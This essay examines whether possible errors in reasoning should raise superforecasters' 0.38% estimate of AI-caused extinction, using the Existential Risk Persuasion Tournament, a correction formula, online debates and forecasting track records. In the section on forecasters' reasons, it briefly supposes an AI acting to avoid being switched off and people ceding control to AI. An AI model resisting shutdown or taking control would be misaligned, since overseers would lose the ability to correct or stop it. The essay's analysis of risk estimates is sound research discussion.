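# Does model uncertainty undermine forecasters' very low AI extinction estimates?

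## What the forecasters estimated about AI extinction

Researchers have tried for some years to put a number on the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. One of the largest attempts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023. Its participants came from two groups. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Domain experts are people whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a risk such as AI or nuclear war, not for a forecasting record. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The median AI expert put it at 3%. (A median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size.)

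Critics of the lower figure can object to the confidence it implies without claiming to know that AI is dangerous. Anyone who gives a 0.38% chance of extinction is 99.62% sure that it won't happen, and the reasoning behind that much confidence might contain a mistake. This possibility is called model uncertainty, where "model" means a line of reasoning, not an AI system. If the superforecasters followed one line of reasoning to 0.38% and stopped there, the figure may well be too low, and a simple formula can correct it. But they may have already allowed for being wrong, in which case 0.38% is an all-things-considered estimate and a further correction would count the same doubt twice.

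Superforecasters also rely heavily on base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no obvious reference class for AI extinction.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament's 169 participants must have included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of the institute's summaries reverses these numbers, but the public data contain answers from 88 superforecasters to the AI extinction question. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, and the 3% is their median estimate.

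The label "superforecaster" has a fairly strict meaning. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies it to people who finished in the top 2% in any year of a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who achieved high accuracy on the public platform Good Judgment Open. Some participants in the 2022 tournament doubted that the organisers had applied it so strictly. One said that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster when they weren't one. These few anecdotes don't establish how common the problem was.

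The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They typically spent dozens of hours on the work. The organisers later put experts and superforecasters in mixed teams, where each side could try to persuade the other.

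It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best earned more. The institute also paid for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' views, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of extinction. Defenders of the low figure cite this result, but it is limited evidence for that figure. Superforecasters beat experts at the scoring mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting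 the experts. Superforecasters are a small social circle who talk to each other a lot, so the scores may partly measure how well people knew the group they were predicting.

Four months of discussion did not materially move either side, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament report. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no result was going to embarrass them soon. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, participants also blamed hastily written notes, teammates known only by anonymous usernames, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. A commenter there pointed to the dropout rates, which were 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed to the end may not be typical of their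 fields. About 42% of the expert sample had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people from the two camps together for a longer attempt to find out why they disagreed.

### The questions and the medians

To count as extinction, AI had to cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by the date in question. If AI systems seized control but left a few million people alive and powerless, that would not count. The institute also asked about catastrophe, meaning that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of all people within five years, or about 800 million people today. The superforecasters' median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%.

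| AI extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Expert figure divided by superforecaster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The superforecasters estimated a one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction by 2030. The two groups' estimates differed by a much larger factor for the next few years than for the whole century.

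The superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction was 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25% of theirs. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the two groups had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mostly about whether one would happen at all.

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction was not especially low compared with their other estimates. Their median was 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war. When the institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

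### The reasons they gave

Each team wrote up its members' arguments. Forecasters with low estimates discussed logistics at length. Killing all but 5,000 people would mean reaching those who live on islands and in jungles and deserts. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI whose only goal was to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down.

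Many also doubted that powerful enough AI would arrive in time. They argued that it might require a fundamental breakthrough beyond the methods of 2022, and that AI enthusiasts had a long history of predicting advances too early. Others expected governments to regulate dangerous systems, or people to keep AI away from critical infrastructure because the risk would be obvious.

Forecasters arguing for higher estimates pointed to the speed of AI progress over the previous decade. They thought that people would hand control to AI systems because doing so would be much more efficient, and that humanity might get only a few attempts at making a very powerful system safe.

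A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much of the low estimate came from doubts about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they were asked to assume AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, though only about twenty experts answered.

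Even if the superforecasters had been sure that AGI was coming, the typical one would still have been 99% confident that it would not kill everyone by 2100. Slow timelines lower their extinction estimates by a factor of about four. The rest of the explanation lies in their beliefs about logistics, regulation and the goals AI systems would have, so a critic who thinks the superforecasters reasoned badly has to find fault with those beliefs as well.

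### The spread behind the medians

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 summarizes the answers of 89 people who disagreed widely. The lowest answer above zero was about one in a hundred billion, and the highest was around 100 billion times that.

Seven of the 163 people across all groups answered exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. The objection about model uncertainty applies most strongly to these answers, because a forecast of zero leaves no room for error. A forecast of one in a hundred billion seems little better. But these extreme answers don't explain the superforecasters' low median, because removing the six zeros would move it up only three places in the ranked list of answers.

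The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Estimates this far apart cannot all be about right, so many of these experts must be badly wrong too.

Because the answers are so spread out, the choice of average matters a lot. Suppose nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 5%. The gap was also large in an analysis of all the tournament's answers on AI extinction, which left out the zeros and converted each answer into a yearly risk. The median was 0.0129% a year, or about 1% by 2100. The mean was 0.120% a year, roughly nine times the median. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, was 0.0055% a year, less than half the median.

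The superforecasters' answers for 2030 were even more lopsided. Their median was one in a million, but at least one of them began the tournament at 21.9%.

None of these averages is the correct one. A median ignores how far the dissenters' estimates are from the rest, and a few very worried forecasters can determine the mean. There is still a case for using the mean if you don't know whose reasoning to trust, because it treats every forecaster's view as possibly right. Quoting only the median makes the superforecasters sound more united, and more confident as a group, than they were.

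The report's 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk is narrow, with the top only about twice the bottom. As a commenter explained under the institute's announcement, the interval describes uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say. It does not measure how unsure each forecaster was, or how likely the whole group was to be wrong.

### How the question format changes the answer

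The institute also surveyed the general public, and here it found something quite alarming for anyone who takes these numbers literally. When the survey asked for percentages in the usual way, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5%. Other respondents saw examples of very unlikely events and gave their answers as odds, in the form "1 in X". Their median was about a million times lower. (Published accounts give it as either 1 in 15 million or 1 in 30 million.)

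That experiment changed both the odds format and the examples, so it is not clear which affected the answers. People mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where the numbers fall between 5% and 95%, and odds in settings like lotteries. Either cue could raise or lower an answer.

An employee of the institute, replying to commenters in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter answered that even a smaller effect could be large, since the original was a factor of a million. Neither had data on this. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that "we don't know how to elicit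 forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the tournament's figures.

This worry applies to the experts' 3% as much as to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. A sceptic could argue that the list pulled the experts' estimates up towards 5%. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that the material had instead kept estimates down, because others had seen the 10% in it as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look even crazier by going above it.

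### Newer estimates

The tournament forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the participants have not updated them since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers how the early questions turned out. Superforecasters' current views on extinction are harder to establish.

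Since 2025, people arguing online have cited a figure of 0.15% by 2100, usually as evidence that superforecasters remain unworried. It comes from the full write-up of a pilot study of ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting, which METR and the institute published in August 2025. According to a footnote in the write-up, participants gave an intuitive impression of this risk rather than a detailed forecast. The figure reflects only ten superforecasters' impressions, so it can't show that superforecasters have lowered their estimate since 2022.

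The pilot's main questions, which are more informative, were about a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 and extreme events that might follow, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling in a single year. The median superforecaster gave the acceleration an 8% chance, and the median expert gave it 20%. When METR asked them to assume that AI systems could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were close, at 18% for superforecasters and 20.5% for experts. But for each extreme event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, and assuming a sharp acceleration did not close that gap. The pattern was similar in 2022, when superforecasters' estimate was still only 1% after they assumed AGI. METR warns that the sample was small and that some of the medians are fragile.

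Larger surveys from 2026 show superforecasters taking AI more seriously in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an April and May survey, both superforecasters and experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The next round, in May and June, included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the experts.

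Fifty deaths is far fewer than eight billion, however, so a forecaster could consistently give the harm event a 70% chance and extinction 0.38%. The same survey also covered AI catastrophe, again defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures come from a different panel and depend on assumptions about progress, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12% from 2022.

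## How to correct a low estimate for possible errors in the reasoning

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, and you can't find anything wrong with it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that you still shouldn't take the number at face value, because it is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Out of a billion arguments that look sound, many will have a hidden flaw, so the chance of a flaw in this one is probably much larger than one in a billion. Most of the probability of catastrophe may then come from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

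The three were researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their test case was particle physics. Their argument has the same structure as the objection to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, and their formula gives the size of the correction.

### How arguments fail, and how often

Ord and colleagues separate mistakes of theory, model and calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of this asteroid and the bodies that pull on it, and then a lot of arithmetic. ("Model" is narrower here than in the objection to the superforecasters, where it means a whole line of reasoning.)

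Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

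The rate of such mistakes is harder to estimate. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model gave an estimated rate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never noticed. For calculation errors, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. They thought one error per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess for people who assess risks. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

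These figures don't transfer easily to the tournament, because the superforecasters mostly made judgements rather than long calculations. Simple slips did happen. One participant complained that teammates gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The more worrying possibility is that forecasters had a mistaken picture of how AI will develop, and retraction rates don't measure how common that kind of error is.

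### The particle colliders

Before physicists switched on two large colliders, including the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or a form of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. An influential 1999 analysis put RHIC's risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

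The safety case did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on cosmic rays having caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

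The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was more robust because it had several layers of argument. If black holes did not evaporate as physicists expected, a second argument, about electric charge, still applied. If that also failed, there was a third, based on how long dense stars survive. The analysis did not give a probability of disaster. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, later spoke at a conference of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that low.

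Ord and colleagues asked what it would take for the collider to be acceptably safe. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and suppose (generously, they thought) that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. Then the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They could see no good argument for a figure that low. They showed that the safety report was not enough to settle the matter, though not that the collider was dangerous.

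### The formula

The correction is a weighted average of two cases, one where the reasoning is sound and one where it isn't:

total risk = r(1 − q) + sq

Here r is the estimate if the reasoning is sound, q is the chance that it is unsound, and s is the risk in that case. In the paper's example, r is one in a billion, and q and s are both one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate.

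For the superforecasters, r is 0.38%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and that the risk would then be 3%, the same as the AI experts' median. The first part of the formula is 0.342% and the second is 0.3%, so the total is 0.64%. Other assumptions give these totals:

| Chance that the reasoning is wrong (q) | s = 1% | s = 3% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44% | 0.64% | 2.34% |
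| 30% | 0.57% | 1.17% | 6.27% |

Most of these changes are modest. But for a forecaster who starts at one in a billion, setting q at 10% and s at 3% gives a total of 0.3%, which is three million times the original estimate and practically unaffected by it.

The correction greatly raises an estimate only when sq is much larger than r. For the superforecasters, r is 0.38%, so this would take fairly pessimistic assumptions. The argument that discredits a one-in-a-billion estimate may therefore not even double theirs.

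Correcting a low estimate for possible errors in the reasoning might not raise it. The correction changes the estimate by q(s − r), where q is the chance that the reasoning fails, s is the risk if it does, and r is the original estimate. The change is negative if s is smaller than r. Ord and colleagues point out that when r is extremely low, practically any value of s will be higher. That is convincing when r is one in a billion, but at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the claim that s is higher needs an argument. If the risk would be only 0.1% when their reasoning fails, a 10% chance of failure lowers their estimate to 0.35%.

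Having several independent arguments for a low estimate also helps, because all of them would have to fail for the reasoning to fail. The superforecasters argued that powerful AI may be a long way off, that governments may regulate it, and that killing people in remote places is hard. But these arguments may not be independent. If AI became far more capable than the superforecasters expected, they could be wrong about both when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

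Ord and colleagues also considered that their own paper might be wrong. They calculated that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, a one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million. The same exercise removes most of the correction to the 0.38% estimate. Someone who gives the corrected figure of 0.64% only a 10% chance of being the right one to use ends up at 0.41%.

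### Have the forecasters already allowed for this?

The main reply to the objection is that it counts the same doubt twice. In the formula, r has to be the risk assuming that the reasoning is sound. A scientific calculation usually gives that number, but a person's forecast may already allow for errors in the reasoning. A superforecaster might have arrived at 0.1%, worried that they were missing something, and put down 0.38%. Applying the formula to that all-things-considered estimate would adjust for the same worry a second time.

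This mistake would grow if the correction were repeated. With q at 10% and s at 3%, the first correction raises the estimate from 0.38% to 0.64%, the second raises it to 0.88%, and the tenth raises it to about 2.1%. With further repetitions, the estimate approaches 3% whatever the forecaster originally believed.

*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how far people should defer to others, distinguishes a "credence by my lights" from a "credence all things considered". Someone might find a claim 80% likely on their own view of the evidence, but settle on 60% after allowing for the opinions of equally capable people. The essay recommends that people usually publish the first number, because others can then combine it with their own views without double counting. But it's hard to tell which kind a published number is, and the essay says few people outside the rationalist and effective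 altruist communities make the distinction at all. If the superforecasters reported the first kind, it is legitimate to correct their estimates for possible errors in their reasoning.

A critic can also cite a footnote in *Probing the Improbable*, which points out that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed. But a forecaster can adjust their estimate if they don't trust the argument behind it. The adjustment may be too small, but a critic who thinks so has to give a reason.

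One way to test the reply that 0.38% already includes the allowance for error is to work out what the forecaster must then believe. The product sq cannot be more than 0.38%, so q can be at most about 12.7% if s is 3%, and about 1.9% if s is 20%. These limits assume that the forecaster's main line of reasoning gives no risk. If it gives 0.1%, the limits fall to about 9.7% and 1.4%.

The first of these seems fairly reasonable, since it describes a superforecaster who thinks there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that their own reasoning is wrong and the AI experts' 3% is right. The second is much harder to accept, because it requires the forecaster to be more than 98% sure that they haven't missed anything that would raise the risk to 20%, for a technology that did not exist when they made the forecast. The double-counting reply therefore works quite well if being wrong means a risk of a few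 percent, but badly if it means tens of percent.

It also works less well for earlier dates. If s is the experts' median for each date, the superforecasters' median allows q to be at most 2.7% for 2050 and 0.5% for 2030. Some of that extra confidence is justified, since the near future is easier to predict. But nothing can justify the lowest nonzero answer from a superforecaster for 2100, which was at most one in a hundred billion. With s at 3%, that forecaster's chance of being wrong would have to be below one in three billion.

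### The objection in online debates

People have raised this objection to low AI estimates mostly in forum threads and comment sections. One target was the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, when reviewing a report on AI systems that seek power. A commenter under *Reviews of Is power seeking AI an existential risk* "guffawed" at the number and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because if you divide your belief among millions of possibilities, most of them must get a tiny share. (Ord and colleagues accept something similar, citing the point that nobody could run a lottery without getting very small probabilities right.) The second commenter still found some of the reviewers' numbers "pretty ridiculous".

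The formula supports that reaction. If the chance of an error (q) is 10% and s is 3%, Thorstad's estimate would rise about 15,000-fold. For his figure to be an all-things-considered estimate with the same s, q would have to be below one in 150,000.

*Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a 2024 thread on the online forum LessWrong, discussed the superforecasters' figures. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad. One skeptical participant thought that figures like 0.4% made sense only on the condition that "my reasoning process is good, I haven't massively missed some factor". They would give a probability of about 0.1% to 1% to aliens or conspiracy theories, which they would normally just say they didn't believe in. They could not see how anyone got that confident about an event with no precedent.

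The other main participant defended the superforecasters on their track record. They argued that most people are terrible at turning vague considerations into probabilities, and that superforecasters are demonstrably good at it. They also thought the past was informative because trends tend to persist. The history of pandemics and wars, for example, provided direct evidence about other causes of extinction. Even low interest rates on government bonds suggested that investors did not expect everyone to die.

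The doubter replied that extrapolating from chemical explosives would have ruled out nuclear weapons. The doubter also suspected that short-range forecasting rewards people for ignoring rare disasters, since a forecaster who always dismisses them will look good until one happens. This is a decent explanation of how someone with an excellent record could still have q wrong for extinction. The defender conceded that superforecasters deserved less deference on long-range questions. But if the effect were strong enough to justify discarding their views, practised forecasters would have to do worse than complete beginners at long range, which the defender found implausible.

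Neither raised the double-counting reply directly, and neither estimated the chance of error or the risk that would follow from it. They agreed to stop once they had identified their disagreement, which was over how far to trust superforecasters to turn base rates and qualitative arguments into a probability.

### The same doubt about high estimates

AI experts can be wrong too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind their 3% fails, and that the risk would then be 0.1%. Their estimate only falls to 2.71%, because a 10% chance of error can lower an estimate by at most a tenth, though it can multiply a tiny one many times over. The small change doesn't show that the experts are more reliable. In percentage points, the two corrections are about the same size: the experts' figure falls by 0.29 points, and the superforecasters' rises by 0.26 points if s is 3%.

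The experts might also have erred in the other direction. If s is 20%, the same 10% chance of error raises their estimate to 4.7%.

Ord and colleagues note that the situation is symmetric, so uncertainty about an argument also lowers an extremely high estimate. Someone who is 99% sure of extinction, with q at 10% and s at 3%, should lower their estimate to 89.4%, which raises their estimated chance of survival from 1% to 10.6%.

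*How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a 2023 LessWrong thread, argued that AI safety has no settled theory yet, so anyone who gives a probability below 10% or above 90% is claiming to know more than the field does. One commenter, whose own estimate was above 90%, again used the double-counting reply, saying they had already left about 10% for errors in their overall model.

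Another commenter denied that ignorance should push probability estimates towards the middle. They gave the example of an airliner that has lost nearly all its controls, whose pilot can't say where it will come down but knows that few of the possible landings are good. Someone replied with the example of a ship, which just bobs harmlessly when it can't steer.

### Where s would have to come from

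Whether AI is more like the airliner or the ship depends on the value of s, which the formula doesn't provide. To choose s, a forecaster has to estimate how likely extinction is if their best reasoning about it has failed. Ord and colleagues called this the most difficult part of the equation to estimate, and they thought hardly anyone would claim to know it for the collider.

Setting s at 50% whenever you know nothing about it would make almost any disaster look likely. With q at 10%, it would raise the superforecasters' estimate to 5.3%. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument forbids dropping a pencil, since our physics might be wrong and dropping it might destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risk from AI can't be dismissed this way, because people have described ways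 AI could cause extinction. However, we can't tell from those descriptions whether s is 1% or 20%.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for giving a surprising claim a probability of, say, 1% without significant new evidence, and then relying on the high stakes to complete the argument. A critic who picks 20% for s without such evidence and concludes that the real risk is 2.34% is open to this complaint. Using the experts' 3% is less arbitrary, but then the correction is only as good as the experts' judgement, which the superforecasters were disputing.

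The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that AI extinction has no suitable reference class and that putting numbers on it makes speculation look like measurement. If they are right, neither the superforecasters' 0.38% nor the experts' 3% is justified, and a critic could not put a reliable value of s into the formula to show that either figure is too low.

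## What the forecasters' record says about their reliability

Using the correction formula requires a value for q, the chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is wrong, and their record is the obvious place to look for one. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but many of the tournament's 172 questions had much earlier dates, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025.

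### The AI questions

Both groups did badly on four questions about AI tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary school students. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about passages several thousand words long. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

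| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Expert figure divided by superforecaster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so one such event happening doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. With 38 questions, a few unlikely outcomes were bound to occur. But four occurred on the same subject and in the same direction, which is more suspicious. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

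The last column of the table shows how many times as likely each result was on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. For the MATH result, the ratio is 2.3. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, so someone who started out evenly split between the two views would end up more than 98% sure of the experts' view.

But you can only multiply the factors if the results are independent, and they aren't. The same advances in language models raised the scores on all four tests, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would have underestimated all four scores. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the factor is between 2 and 4, and the evenly split person ends up 68% to 79% sure. The right factor is higher than that, but probably far below 65.

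Either way, this is evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the case for a low extinction estimate. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate was 1%, so a typical superforecaster who accepted that their timelines were completely wrong might still give only a third of the experts' 3%. The 1% may be a little low, since AGI well before 2070 would leave more years for something to go wrong. The sceptics in the institute's follow-up study gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and still thought the risk was very low.

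### Other forecasts of AI progress

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters made the same mistake. Both they and AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, but the superforecasters did so by the widest margins. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

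More recent forecasts show the same tendency. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel run by the institute and predicted that AI would score 23% on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from experts and superforecasters, but AI systems reached 53% a year before that date.

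Experts have also made some badly wrong forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a survey whose median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. The actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on two other tests, though they underestimated the score on Cybench by 20 percentage points.

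Predicting how AI will score on tests is also different from predicting how it will affect the world. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Extinction would be an effect on the world, so the superforecasters' poor record on test scores may make them look more wrong about it than they are. But they have underestimated at least one economic measure. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

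### The other resolved questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their AI results are therefore slightly weaker evidence of insight, because people who generally expect rapid technological progress would have forecast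 AI well and hydrogen badly.

The superforecasters' record is also less impressive than readers might expect from their name. Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

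The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and its record on that question would stay perfect unless extinction happened.

### Why the record does not give a value for q

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserve trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero.

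The forecasters' accuracy did not correlate with their extinction estimates, so their record gives no reason to change q. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low estimates, there would be some reason to make q smaller, and if they had mostly given high ones, there would be a reason to make it larger. The result doesn't show whether the superforecasters' reasoning about extinction is sound.

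This may be because skill at short-range questions doesn't carry over to extinction. A forecaster can be right about the price of hydrogen and wrong about whether an AI system would have any reason to kill everyone. Or 38 questions may be too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so a real relationship could have gone undetected. For the same reason, a critic can't use the four bad AI forecasts to estimate an error rate for arguments about extinction.

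The tournament also gave some reason to doubt the high estimates. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions, but not on short-range ones. These proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This fits the researchers' suspicion that participants were looking for confirmation.

The first finding has a more innocent explanation, since anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The second is harder to explain away, because it means the most worried participants overestimated how widely their view was shared. But misjudging other forecasters' views doesn't mean they were wrong about AI. The superforecasters' predictions for 2100 couldn't be tested yet either, so they may also have looked for confirmation of their views.

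### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that look several decades ahead is scarce. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser explains that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check them may no longer exist.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, asked small groups of professionals (13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997) which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them.

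The forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect. On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good results to easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

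People can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead, but this study can't settle a disagreement between 0.38% and 3%. Participants had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so both of the tournament's medians would have been recorded as zero.

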